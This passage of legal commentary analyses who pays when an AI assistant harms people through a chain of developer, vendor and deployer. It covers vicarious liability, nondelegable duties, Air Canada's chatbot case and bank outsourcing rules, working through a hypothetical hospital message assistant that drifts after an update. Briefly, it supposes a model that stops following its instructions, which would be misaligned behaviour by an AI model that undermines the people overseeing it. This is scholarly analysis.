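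Huberman faces the same difficulty and doesn't resolve it. The machine works for its user, which suggests that the user is the employer. But it acts on tendencies its designers built in, which suggests that the employer is the manufacturer or distributor. Huberman thinks either could be the "deployer" and that policy should decide which. This is a large gap when there is a chain of vendors, because the theory explains why somebody should pay for the machine's mistakes but not which firm.

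Courts face a similar problem when one firm lends a worker to another and the worker injures someone. They apply the borrowed-servant rule to decide which firm was the employer at the time. In *Standard Oil v. Anderson* (1909), a winch operator on Standard Oil's payroll was hoisting cargo for a stevedore, a contractor loading a ship. One of the stevedore's men signaled when to hoist and lower. The operator moved a load too early and injured a longshoreman. The US Supreme Court held Standard Oil liable because the signals gave the operator information but did not put him under the stevedore's command.

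The House of Lords reached a similar result in *Mersey Docks v. Coggins & Griffith* (1946). A harbor authority hired out a crane and its driver under a contract that made the driver the servant of the hiring firm. The firm could tell him what to lift but not how to work the crane, so the harbor authority remained liable when he injured a man. The contract could not change who the driver's employer was for the purposes of the injured man's claim.

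By this reasoning, the developer looks like an employer who lends out a worker. The hospital tells the model which messages to answer, while the developer determines how the model works and can change it at any time. The analogy is imperfect because a vendor's system prompt often controls how the work is done in some detail. Still, *Mersey Docks* suggests that a developer should not escape liability simply because its contract makes the deployer responsible for everything the model says.

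The Restatement (Third) favors a more practical test, under which liability should fall on the employer in the better position to prevent the injury. For drift, liability would then depend on the cause. The developer is best placed to prevent a fault in its update, the vendor a fault in its prompt, and the hospital a fault caused by closing its telephone advice line. This is an attractive way to encourage care, but the patient would again need to know what went wrong inside the chain, which the outward-behavior standard had made unnecessary.

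English law allows two employers to be liable at once for the same worker's negligence. *Viasystems v. Thermal Transfer* (2005) involved several layers of contractors, much like an AI supply chain. A factory owner hired a contractor to install air conditioning, the contractor hired a subcontractor for the ducts, and the subcontractor took on a fitter and his assistant from a labor supplier. The assistant crawled through ducting, damaged the sprinkler system and flooded the factory. Both the supplier's fitter and the subcontractor's supervisor could have stopped him. The Court of Appeal held the supplier and the subcontractor vicariously liable and divided the cost equally, since neither firm was personally at fault.

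If a court treated the developer and the hospital this way, the patient could collect the full $2 million from either, and each would end up bearing $1 million. The patient would not have to work out which of them was at fault, and the developer would have a reason to care about what its updates do in hospitals. But an equal split is crude because it would charge the hospital $1 million for an update it could neither see nor refuse. A three-way split would make the vendor pay too, whatever its role. All of these cases concerned human workers, so a court would have to accept the employee analogy before applying any of them to an AI.

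### The case against the analogy

Current law treats AI systems as tools, and Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that discussing vicarious liability for them is as misplaced as proposing to make them legal persons. A deployer is liable only for its own negligence. Herbosch would hold a deployer to a stricter duty the more it knows about the system, so a hospital that had received a clear warning about an update would have to do more than one that had received none. Herbosch argues that developers should generally be strictly liable, with exceptions such as harm that results from a deployer's informed choice.

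The comparison with legal personhood is unfair to Huberman, whose pure legal agent is not a person and could not be sued. The real disagreement is over which firm should be liable without fault. Herbosch's more substantial point is that it should be the firm that can improve the system, but that would require a change in the law. Herbosch acknowledges that courts usually judge an AI's errors as design defects, under a standard of reasonableness, which often leaves the victim or the deployer to bear the loss. Until that changes, a patient injured by an AI that everyone handled reasonably may get nothing, even though a patient injured by a careless nurse would be compensated.

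Kolt uses agency law to understand AI agents, without arguing that it should apply to them directly, and explains why its usual tools may work badly on them. An employer can reward a good employee, watch a doubtful one and dismiss a bad one. But a bonus won't motivate an AI model, and the model may act too quickly for a person to follow and may be expensive to switch off once a business relies on it. Many of its failures also come from a lack of competence, which better incentives won't fix.

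A defender of the analogy can reply that vicarious liability targets the employer, which does care about money. A hospital facing damages has reason to choose its software carefully, test it and replace it if necessary. But this reply works only for precautions the hospital can take. It can discipline a nurse who keeps missing emergencies, but it cannot retrain a model that belongs to somebody else. It also cannot seek repayment from the model, as it could in theory from the nurse. Unless the hospital can recover from the vendor or developer, treating the model as an employee compensates the patient but gives the firm that caused the drift little reason to act. Kolt suggests allocating liability according to each firm's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. That would avoid the question of whether software can be an employee, although it would not be easy to apply in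 court.

### Holding the company to what its AI said

Courts have taken a simpler approach in cases about false statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot told him, contrary to the airline's policy, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare afterward. Air Canada refused the refund. It suggested to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission." It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

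The tribunal based the award on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. It therefore did not need to decide whether a chatbot resembles an employee. Herbosch cites the case as an example of a deployer's own duty of care. Air Canada was liable because it was at fault, having failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal did not explain how much care would have been enough. A hospital that had tested its assistant after every update might have a defense that Air Canada lacked.

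In June 2026, a Munich court also took the direct route, treating Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results, as Google's own statements. This reasoning would fit the hospital case quite well, because the assistant replied through the hospital's portal and the patient had good reason to take the reply as the hospital's advice. It is less useful when an AI causes harm without making a statement, for example by putting an urgent message at the bottom of a queue.

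Neither decision settled a dispute between layered vendors. Air Canada was the only company before the tribunal, and Google both develops its model and runs the search engine. The cases support holding the company that presents an AI's words to the public responsible for them, but they say nothing about whether that company can pass the loss to a vendor or developer. (The Workday litigation, which a later section covers, raises a different question, because there the supposed agent is the software vendor and not the software.)

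### Laws against blaming the AI

Legislatures have begun to rule out the argument that Air Canada tried. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm, so it covers developers, vendors and deployers. As Yao explains, these defendants cannot use the system's autonomous operation as a defense in itself. Connecticut has adopted its own bar on this defense in SB 5.

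Under California's statute, the hospital could not defend itself by arguing that the assistant had decided by itself to reassure the patient. The statute does not create a new claim, however, or make the hospital the assistant's employer. The patient must still prove negligence, a defect or some other ground of liability. Defendants can also present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so the hospital could still argue that no one there could have foreseen the change and that the developer, which made the update, should bear most of the blame.

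## Can a company meet its duty by choosing a competent vendor?

A hospital that chose its software vendor carefully often has a good defense, but that defense may fail against a patient. The hospital's managers could say that they know medicine, not machine learning, and that no one could reasonably expect them to do more than choose a reputable vendor and check its references. Some duties are nondelegable, however, which means that the hospital can give the work to a specialist but remains liable if the specialist does it carelessly.

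A client is ordinarily not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, and this rule favors the hospital. The contractor decides how to do the work, so it can usually do more than the client to prevent an accident, and it can include the cost of insurance in its price. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's 1965 summary of accident law, states this rule in section 409 and follows it with twenty sections of exceptions.

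Sections 410 to 415 cover the hirer's own carelessness, such as choosing an incompetent contractor, or keeping control of part of the work and handling that part badly. If the hospital bought its message assistant from a vendor that had never tested it on realistic messages, the hospital might be liable for choosing that vendor. Sections 416 to 429 contain the nondelegable duties, which make a hirer liable for a contractor's negligence even if it chose the contractor carefully. The Restatement (Third) keeps most of these duties but classes them as vicarious liability, while English and Australian judges say the hirer has broken its own duty. Under either approach, a hirer may have to pay damages even if it was not careless.

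### The driver and the mechanic

In October 1968, the Supreme Court of California decided two cases about failed brakes on the same day. In *Maloney v. Rath*, Ramona Rath's brakes failed as she pulled into a left-turn lane behind Kathleen Maloney's car, and she hit it. A mechanic had overhauled the brakes three months earlier and badly fitted a hydraulic hose, which rubbed against a front wheel until it burst. About two weeks before the accident, he had inspected and repaired the car after another collision, without touching the brakes. Rath had no warning, and only a mechanic could have noticed the wear.

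The court agreed that Rath had not been negligent but still held her liable. Chief Justice Roger Traynor held that a driver's duty to take reasonable care of the brakes is nondelegable, so Rath was liable for her mechanic's carelessness. He declined to make drivers strictly liable for brake failures. He imagined an accident in which one car's brakes and another's stoplight had both failed, and thought that only the legislature could work out who should be strictly liable to whom then. An AI supply chain raises the same difficulty, since an update, a prompt and a hospital's records may combine to produce one bad reply.

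Traynor's reasons were practical. The driver benefits most from the car and chooses the mechanic. She can insist on one who has money and can demand an indemnity from him, and her own liability insurance spreads the risk. Most of this applies to a hospital that chooses a vendor. The indemnity point is weaker for a hospital, because it has little power to change a large developer's terms for supplying its model, while a driver can easily go to another garage.

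The court also relied on two sections of the Restatement. Section 424 applies when a statute or regulation requires specific safeguards, as California's Vehicle Code did for brakes, so it would help the patient only if some rule required them for tools like the message assistant. Section 423 applies to activities that threaten death or serious injury unless someone maintains the equipment carefully. Sorting messages from surgical patients might qualify, since a missed blood clot can kill. But a court might hesitate because the assistant fails to notice a danger that the illness created, while bad brakes create the danger themselves.

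The companion case, *Clark v. Dziabas* (1968), shows the limits of the duty. Bodo Dziabas's brakes failed because a hydraulic line broke where somebody had repaired it with solder. An expert called the soldering "very amateurish," but nobody knew who had done it or when. Dziabas had bought the car used about a year before the accident. The dealer had later overhauled the brakes, and a service station had adjusted them five weeks before the crash. The court held that Dziabas had to prove that he had been careful and that neither business had been negligent. It gave him a chance to show that the soldering was done before he bought the car and that no reasonable inspection would have found it. If he showed this, he would not be liable, because neither he nor anyone he had hired would have been careless.

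A nondelegable duty is therefore not a guarantee of safety, and it doesn't make a driver liable for everyone who ever worked on the car. Whoever soldered the line before Dziabas owned the car may have been careless, but that person wasn't working for him.

No court has applied these cases to a foundation model, so one can only infer how they would affect the hospital. A flaw that the assistant had when the hospital bought it resembles the soldering done before the purchase. A flaw that arrives in an update, while the hospital is paying the vendor to keep the assistant working, looks more like the mechanic's badly fitted hose. In *Clark*, the court noted that both businesses might have been negligent in failing to detect the bad soldering, even if neither had done it. This suggests that if a vendor skips a reasonable test after an update, the patient could win by proving that the vendor should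 have caught the change, without proving that the developer was careless in making it.

The patient would still have a harder task than Clark did. Dziabas had to disprove negligence because a driver whose brakes violate the Vehicle Code is presumed negligent. Without a similar statute, the patient would have to prove that the vendor was negligent, and most of the evidence would be in the vendor's records.

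### A patient in the hospital's care

Maloney was a stranger to Rath, but patients have a prior relationship with their hospital. In English law, this can make the hospital's duty nondelegable even when the work is not especially dangerous. The leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a swimming lesson held in school hours at a public pool. The council responsible for her school had hired a contractor to run the lessons, and the contractor had supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard. The UK Supreme Court held that the council would be liable if either had been negligent, and sent the case back for a trial of the facts.

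Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, wanted "to prevent the exception from eating up the rule," so he set out five features that such cases share. The claimant must be a patient or a child, or otherwise especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection. The patient with the swollen calf meets this requirement.

The claimant must also have been in the defendant's custody, charge or care before the negligent act, in a relationship from which a court can infer a positive duty to protect. The hospital operated on the patient and invited messages about the recovery, so its care probably continued after the patient went home. But Lord Sumption added that these relationships involve some control over the claimant, and a hospital has much less control over someone writing from home than a school has over a child in a pool. Someone who used the assistant without being a patient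 would have an even weaker claim. Lord Sumption approved an earlier decision that a hospital was not liable for an outside laboratory's analysis of a tissue sample, because the hospital was not treating the person concerned.

The claimant must also have no control over how the defendant performs its duty. Patients do not choose the software behind a hospital's portal, and few would know which company made it.

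The defendant must then have delegated a function that is an integral part of its duty, and the third party must be exercising the defendant's care of the claimant. Deciding which messages a nurse should see is plainly part of looking after surgical patients, but it is much less clear that the hospital has delegated this decision to the vendor. The swimming teacher was at the pool, in charge of the children, whereas the vendor's engineers may never see a patient's message and may think of themselves as selling software, not caring for anyone.

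Finally, the third party must have been negligent in performing the delegated function, not in something collateral to it. If the vendor's job is to sort messages, failing to retest the assistant after an update is negligence in that job, while carelessly sending the hospital's invoices to the wrong address is collateral.

In *Woodland*, Lord Sumption also treated the school's function as passing to the contractor and through her to the swimming teacher, so delegation can extend beyond the firm the defendant hired. He added that a defendant may be liable even if it has no control over how the contractor works. He relied partly on an Australian case in which the federal government was liable for an injury at a school that New South Wales ran for it, although it could not direct the teachers. By this reasoning, a hospital could not defend itself by saying it could not see or refuse the developer's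 update.

Lady Hale, who agreed with Lord Sumption, wrote that a hospital's responsibility for its patients is "not discharged simply by choosing apparently competent people to do it." She imagined three girls who suffer the same injury in swimming lessons. One attends an expensive private school, another a school whose council employs its own swimming teachers, and the third a small state school that uses a contractor. She thought ordinary people would be perplexed if the first two girls could sue their schools but the third could not.

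Suppose, in an example similar to hers, that three patients send the same message about a swollen calf and get the same bad advice, one from a nurse the hospital employs, one from an agency nurse and one from the assistant. The first two can hold the hospital liable if the nurse was careless. It would be odd if the third had no claim only because the hospital had automated the job. Lord Sumption made a related point that schools' own employees did most of the work now outsourced to contractors until fairly recently, so the duty largely preserves a liability that schools already had. However, both judges were comparing human workers, and neither considered a machine.

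The legal scholar Glanville Williams objected to nondelegable duties in 1956, arguing that only the party at fault should pay and that contractors are often richer than the people who hire them. Lady Hale replied that large organizations now often outsource work to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. Both points can apply in an AI supply chain. The vendor may be unable to pay damages, which is a reason to let the patient sue the hospital, but the developer may be far richer than either the vendor or the hospital.

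The firms can agree among themselves who finally pays, whichever of them the patient sues. Lord Blackburn said in 1881 that a hirer may obtain an indemnity from its contractor, but "cannot thereby relieve himself from liability to those injured." If only the vendor was careless, the hospital could seek the full damages from the vendor.

American courts have been more cautious about hospitals. They often hold a hospital liable for independent doctors in its emergency room because the patient reasonably believed the hospital was providing the treatment. Section 429 of the Restatement (Second) states a similar rule. That rule would fit the message assistant, as would the Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries, though a clear notice about who supplies the service might weaken the claim. The Alaska Supreme Court went further in *Jackson v. Power* (1987), holding that a hospital could not delegate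 its duty to provide careful emergency-room treatment. The state legislature later narrowed that rule.

### When the delegate disobeys

A vendor's contract will normally forbid the behavior that injured the patient, and the vendor's prompt may forbid it too. The hospital could argue that its duty covers careless performance of the task but not conduct that everyone had prohibited. In Australia, a February 2026 decision has made this argument much harder.

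In *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026), the High Court of Australia held a diocese liable, by five to two, for a priest's repeated assaults on a 13-year-old boy at the priest's home in 1969. The majority found that the diocese had breached a nondelegable duty, although it could not be vicariously liable after *Bird v DP* because the priest was not its employee. The diocese had put the priest in a position that required him to form relationships with children, and it alone could supervise him. It therefore had to ensure that reasonable care was taken of children who were in the priest's care because of his role.

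The diocese relied on *New South Wales v Lepore* (2003), in which the same court had said that nondelegable duties do not extend to intentional crimes. The majority overruled *Lepore* on this point. They reasoned that an assault on someone in a delegate's care is necessarily a failure to take reasonable care of that person, so it would make little sense to hold a school liable when a teacher is careless but not when a teacher deliberately harms a student.

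They denied that this made liability absolute. The harm must be reasonably foreseeable, and either the diocese or its delegate must have failed to take reasonable care. Foster (2026), in *Non-delegable duty and intentional torts*, describes the result as strict but not absolute liability, because somebody must have been at fault, though not necessarily the diocese.

The decision clearly covers some conduct by vendors. Suppose a vendor learns that hospitals renew their contracts more often when nurses have fewer messages to read, so it deliberately tells the assistant to pass on fewer. If the vendor is its delegate, an Australian hospital could no longer avoid liability by arguing that the vendor acted on purpose.

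A model that doesn't follow its instructions is a harder case. The priest in *AA* was a person, the diocese had given him his role, and his assaults were wrongs in themselves. The decision does not settle whether software can commit a tort, so it doesn't make the hospital liable merely because the model didn't follow its prompt.

The decision does help a patient who can show that someone at the vendor was careless. The hospital might argue that it hired the vendor to run an obedient assistant and that disobedience is outside that task. But if the duty can cover a crime that a priest hid from his bishop, it should also cover a vendor's careless failure to notice that its model had stopped following instructions. The hospital would also struggle to show that such behavior was unforeseeable, because developers themselves now publish accounts of it.

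Critics of nondelegable duties complain that a blameless defendant could have done nothing to avoid liability. The majority disagreed, citing precautions an earlier judge had suggested for schools, such as unannounced inspections and encouraging pupils and teachers to report odd behavior. A hospital could similarly send the assistant test messages without warning the vendor and ask nurses to report strange replies. These precautions would make an injury less likely, but they would not be a defense if the vendor had been careless.

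Foster also quotes a 2023 New South Wales judgment about companies that supply workers to other firms. The supplier may be liable when the other firm carelessly injures a worker, even if the supplier had no chance to intervene, but that may affect how the two companies share the loss. A hospital that could not have known about an update might therefore owe the patient full compensation and still have a strong claim to recover most or all of it.

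How far *AA* extends beyond children is uncertain. Foster asks whether a hospital should be strictly liable if a contracted cleaner abuses a patient, and says courts will have to decide how closely the wrong must be connected to the work. Sorting patients' messages is much closer to a hospital's care of its patients than cleaning is, so in the message assistant's case it should be harder to show that the hospital delegated anything than to show this connection.

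### A task or a tool?

The employer in *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959) had also chosen its supplier well. Davie, a maintenance fitter, was hammering a drift, a metal bar about a foot long, to knock out a metal key when a chip flew off the drift into his eye. The manufacturer had negligently made the metal too hard, then sold the drift to a supplier, which sold it to Davie's employer. Apart from that mistake, all three firms were reputable or careful, and nobody could reasonably have expected the supplier or the employer to test the tool.

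Davie won against the manufacturer but wanted his employer to be liable too. An employer's duty to provide safe equipment was already nondelegable, so the House of Lords had to decide whether buying a tool amounts to delegating that duty. It unanimously held that it does not. Viscount Simonds accepted that an employer cannot escape its duty by giving the work to an expert, but he did not think a manufacturer became the employer's delegate merely because the employer had bought its goods. He warned that an employer might otherwise be liable for carelessness anywhere in a chain that began with "the delving of the raw material in a distant continent."

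Parliament changed the result for employees ten years later. Under the *Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969*, if an employee is injured at work by an equipment defect that is wholly or partly a third party's fault, the law treats the injury as also caused by the employer's negligence. The employee doesn't have to identify the third party. The employer cannot exclude this liability by agreement, but it can still seek repayment from whoever was at fault.

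A similar rule for patients would remove much of the difficulty that a chain of vendors creates. The patient would have to show that a defect was somebody's fault, but not whether the vendor or the developer was to blame. The 1969 Act does not cover patients. If an AI tool wrongly reports that a hospital patient is not infectious, and both a nurse and the patient in the next bed become ill, the nurse might be able to use the Act, but the other patient could not.

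Even the nurse's claim would be uncertain. "Equipment" includes machinery, vehicles, aircraft and clothing, but the Act does not mention software. The House of Lords later read the word broadly enough to include a paving stone that broke while a laborer was moving it. But Jackson and Ascough (2025) write in *Defining "equipment" under the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969* that very few decisions have considered its meaning.

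*Davie* remains the main obstacle for patients in English law. Its facts closely match the AI supply chain, in which the developer made the model, the vendor sold a product containing it, and the hospital bought that product in good faith. If the assistant is a tool like the drift in *Davie*, the hospital is not liable for the developer's or vendor's mistakes.

There is a strong argument that the assistant is different from the drift in *Davie*, which the manufacturer had finished before the employer bought it. The vendor runs the assistant every day, and the developer can change the model at any time. Lord Reid thought in *Davie* that an employer would be liable for a contractor hired to carry out the employer's own duty if the employer's staff might normally do the work, at least where a reasonable inspection would reveal the bad workmanship. Nurses normally answer patients' messages, so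 the vendor seems to fit this description. The developer probably doesn't, because a hospital's staff wouldn't normally train a foundation model.

The line between contractors and sellers was never very clear. In *Employer's Liability for Defective Equipment*, a student note on *Davie*, Anderson pointed out that an employer who bought a drift from a manufacturer's stock would not be liable for the manufacturer's negligence, but might be if the manufacturer made it to order. Anderson saw no policy justification for the difference. AI products make the line even harder to draw, since a vendor may sell every hospital the same basic assistant and then write special instructions for each.

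A vendor should count as the hospital's delegate when its product completes part of the hospital's care without staff checking it. Regular updates are not enough, since the hospital's word processor also receives them and few people would say that its manufacturer cares for the patients. If the assistant only drafts replies, the nurse who edits and sends them is doing the task, and the hospital is liable under respondeat superior if the nurse carelessly approves a bad draft. If the assistant sends its own replies, the hospital has given the task to something outside its staff, and the vendor is the only outside party it has hired to see that the task is done properly. This test is inferred from *Woodland* and Lord Reid's remarks, and no court has adopted it.

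The most direct support for treating such a product as a delegated task comes from a legal statement on AI that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. The taskforce, a government-backed body chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, tries to clarify how English law applies to new technology (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the draft did not discuss nondelegable duties, but the final version gives the example of an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals. In that example, the trust cannot escape liability for a defect in an AI diagnostic tool by pointing to the developer's fault, though it may seek a contribution from the developer.

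The taskforce reached this result without treating AI as an employee. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* reports its view that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. The NHS example helps patients, but it is in tension with *Davie*, since a trust that buys a diagnostic tool looks much like an employer that buys a drift. A court could reconcile the two by holding that diagnosis is the trust's own task, whoever or whatever performs it. The taskforce's statement may persuade judges but does not bind them, and 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that few cases in this area have reached the courts.

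### Where the duty stops

The table applies these cases to the hospital's message assistant. The results are inferences, since all the decisions concern human contractors or ordinary goods.

| Who was careless about the update | If the hospital delegated a task to the vendor | If the hospital bought a tool |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | Hospital liable for its own negligence | Hospital liable for its own negligence |
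| The vendor | Hospital liable | Hospital not liable |
| Only the developer | Uncertain; probably not liable | Hospital not liable |
| Nobody | Hospital not liable | Hospital not liable |

The last row is the most troubling for patients. Suppose the vendor ran 500 saved messages through the updated model and found nothing wrong because none resembled the message about the calf. Suppose the developer had also tested the update with reasonable care. No person was careless, so the patient has no claim based on a nondelegable duty, even though the hospital would have to pay if a nurse had sent the same reply. Huberman's proposal to judge a machine by its outward behavior would close this gap, but only if courts accepted that a machine can be negligent.

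*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues that people can notice how their actions affect others and adjust in time to avoid hurting them, but dynamite and algorithms cannot. It concludes that someone who uses a machine to replace this human attention commits a wrong, even if the machine is efficient and fairly safe, and should be strictly liable for the injuries it causes. Someone who uses a machine only as an aid should be liable for negligence. Under this proposal, the hospital would be strictly liable for replies the assistant sent by itself, but not for drafts that a nurse reviewed.

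This is a proposal for applying strict liability to AI, not a description of how American courts treat it now. It would compensate the patient without anyone having to find a careless engineer, and courts would not have to decide whether a program can be a delegate. Its weakness is the claim that even a reasonable use of AI is wrong in itself. If the assistant missed fewer emergencies than the nurses did, many patients would prefer it, and it is hard to see how the hospital would have wronged them by using it. Compensation and prevention may still be good reasons to make the hospital pay, even if it wronged no one.

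If only the developer was careless, the patient would have to argue that the hospital's task had passed through the vendor to the developer, as the school's task passed through the contractor to the swimming teacher. The comparison is weak because the contractor supplied the teacher for those particular lessons, whereas a developer sells the same model to many customers and may not know the hospital exists. Unless a careful vendor would have caught the developer's mistake, the patient would probably have to sue the developer directly.

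Many people harmed by AI also lack the relationship that *Woodland* requires. For example, a company may screen job applicants with a vendor's product that starts favoring the wrong candidates after an update. The applicants depend on the company's decision, but they are not in its care. Rath owed Maloney a nondelegable duty without such a relationship, but only because bad brakes threaten serious injury and a statute required good ones. Neither reason normally applies to a hiring tool.

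The applicants' claim is also harder because they have lost only money. Both Restatement sections that the court used in *Maloney* concern physical danger, and the Australian formula refers to the care of a person or property. English law may be slightly more flexible, since Lord Sumption said that assuming responsibility can determine the scope of a duty whether the possible loss is physical or economic. But he drew his five features from cases about custody and care, and a bank customer who follows an assistant's bad advice would struggle to satisfy them.

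The bank's customer may not need a nondelegable duty in tort, because a company that contracts to do work carefully normally remains responsible for that work even if someone else does it. But the customer's contract with the bank may limit what the bank owes. Regulators can also require a bank to stay responsible for outsourced work, whatever the terms of its contract with the vendor.

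## Does a regulated firm stay responsible for what it outsources?

A regulated firm usually stays responsible for work it gives to a vendor, regardless of how the common law treats contractors. Suppose a bank buys an AI assistant to answer customers' messages, and a customer reports that someone took $900 from her account. US law generally gives the bank ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it restores the money in the meantime. After a model update, the assistant starts telling such customers that they probably forgot a subscription, and nobody at the bank opens an investigation. If the customer's message counted as notice to the bank, as it probably did, the bank itself has broken the law. Because Congress put this duty on the bank, a court need not decide whether the assistant resembles an employee or whether the vendor is a delegate, and the customer need not find out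 which firm caused the change.

Outsourcing rules, set by statute or by a regulator, keep a firm responsible for functions it buys from a third party. *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (Van Loo, 2020) collects examples from several industries. A drug company that outsources testing to a laboratory is responsible for that laboratory, which the Food and Drug Administration treats as "an extension of the manufacturer's own facility." Federal rules also make trucking companies liable for accidents that independent drivers cause.

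Insurance regulators took a similar approach to software well before today's AI. Around 2000, many insurers used a program called Colossus to suggest how much to pay injured people. Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026) recounts that insurers called the program advisory, although it often put heavy pressure on the staff who settled claims. State regulators investigated Allstate's use of Colossus and settled with the company. Courts and regulators treated the program as part of the insurer's own conduct. The article, by an injury lawyer, states the principle as "Responsibility follows authority." This principle fits Colossus better than a vendor's language model, because insurers could configure Colossus's fixed rules, while a hospital or bank has no authority over a developer's next update.

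### The power to monitor and punish

Van Loo's larger argument is that regulators have turned big companies into gatekeepers. Gatekeepers used to be mainly outsiders such as accountants and lawyers, who could stop misconduct by refusing to sign off on it. Now a regulator may order a large firm to police the smaller firms it works with. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Facebook to oversee app developers, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau won cases against each of the four largest US banks over what their contractors had done. Regulators could have sued the contractors but mostly pursued the banks. (The bureau has cut back its enforcement sharply since 2025.)

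The common law demands much less of a firm that hires a contractor than regulators do. In a 1998 New Jersey case that Van Loo describes, a trucker carrying hot asphalt ran a red light and spilled the load onto another car, severely burning the victim. The trucker had no insurance and a suspended license. The company that hired him had not checked, but the court still refused to hold it liable. By contrast, a banking regulator's 2011 order required HSBC to research its contractors' expertise, reputation and finances, along with any complaints about them.

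Van Loo argues that a firm should answer for a contractor if it has the power to monitor the contractor and to punish it, usually by ending the contract. Courts now weigh more than ten factors to decide whether one company controls another, and Van Loo would put these two powers first. A contractual right to cancel is not enough, because a customer's threat to leave has little force if it provides only a small share of the contractor's revenue.

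Suppose a hospital can cancel its subscription to the message assistant but cannot inspect the model. It pays the vendor $200,000 a year, a tenth of the vendor's revenue, and the vendor pays $50,000 a year to the developer, whose annual revenue is $10 billion. The vendor would work hard to keep the hospital as a customer, but the developer would lose only 0.0005 percent of its revenue if the vendor left, and might not notice.

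The hospital is better placed to monitor than to punish. In Van Loo's examples, monitoring means observing outward behavior. A bank monitors an outside call center by listening to recordings of its calls, and a hospital can likewise read its assistant's replies. But the hospital can't tell from the replies why they changed or whether the next update will change them again. Van Loo's test therefore gives a good reason to hold this hospital responsible for its vendor, but little reason to hold it responsible for the developer. A small clinic with no influence even over the vendor would have a better excuse. Van Loo warns against "holding unsophisticated parties liable for risks they cannot monitor" and suggests lighter liability for small businesses.

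The same test could make the developer a gatekeeper over the vendor. A developer that hosts the model can often detect misuse, and it can ruin a vendor by cutting off access. Van Loo cites a ruling that PayPal plausibly controlled its partners because it set the terms on which their software connected to its payment system. A developer does much the same through its API. On this reasoning, the developer might be liable for a vendor's reckless system prompt. A careless update is the developer's own wrong, so holding it liable for one requires no theory about third parties.

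Monitoring also carries a legal risk. In *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a student-loan company might have approved its debt collectors' illegal calls by staying silent after an audit found signs of them. By that logic, a hospital that notices strange replies and does nothing could be worse off than one that never looked. Van Loo argues that a legal duty to monitor removes the advantage of not looking. That is a strong reason for regulators to specify what firms must check, though Van Loo concedes there is little empirical evidence on the effects of wider third-party liability.

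### Before, during and after the contract

The table compares what five sets of rules require or recommend at each stage. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology risk in finance, has applied since January 2025.

| Rule | Before use | During use | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance (2023) | Research the vendor and its subcontractors; negotiate audit rights | Monitor in proportion to the risk | Plan how to move the work elsewhere |
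| DORA | Assess the vendor and the danger of depending on it | Keep a register of contracts; audit and inspection rights for critical functions | Have an exit plan for critical functions |
| US rule on patient-care decision tools | No separate step | Make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination | No separate step |
| FTC's Rite Aid order | Test the system and assess its risks | Test again at least once a year | Stop using the system if the risks remain |
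| US federal rule on court filings | No separate step | Make a reasonable inquiry before each filing | No separate step |

The current US guidance for banks is *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), issued by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other agencies. On September 11, 2026, the agencies proposed to replace it. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the proposal omits the existing lists of what to consider in contracts and monitoring, and examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. A bank could accept a vendor that refuses site visits or withholds information if other factors made up for it, but the bank would still be liable for what the vendor does when performing regulated banking activities.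 Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies extended the comment period to December 16, 2026. The 2023 guidance stays in place until they finish.

A bank could reasonably prefer this arrangement, since it would choose its own precautions and pay if they failed. But the proposal does not fit drift well. It would direct the most attention to "higher-risk" relationships, meaning those whose disruption could cause a significant violation of law or material financial harm. An assistant that has drifted is not obviously disrupted, because it still answers every message on time, even though some answers are wrong. A bank that thinks mainly about outages might therefore fail to classify the assistant as higher-risk.

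The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) on April 17, recommends that banks test models before using them, compare their outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring them. This applies to a vendor's model even if the vendor withholds the code. But a footnote excludes generative AI, the kind that writes text, and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not the assistant that misread the customer's message, even though the assistant's behavior may change more often.

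Despite the exclusion, banks can't ignore the risk. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expects banks' other risk-management practices to cover these systems. OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) announced that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of them. In the meantime, a bank could apply the guidance to them voluntarily. For example, it could compare the number of customers who report thefts to the assistant with the number of investigations that follow.

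Neither US document is binding, and regulators cannot punish a bank just for not following one. The model guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. Examiners can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

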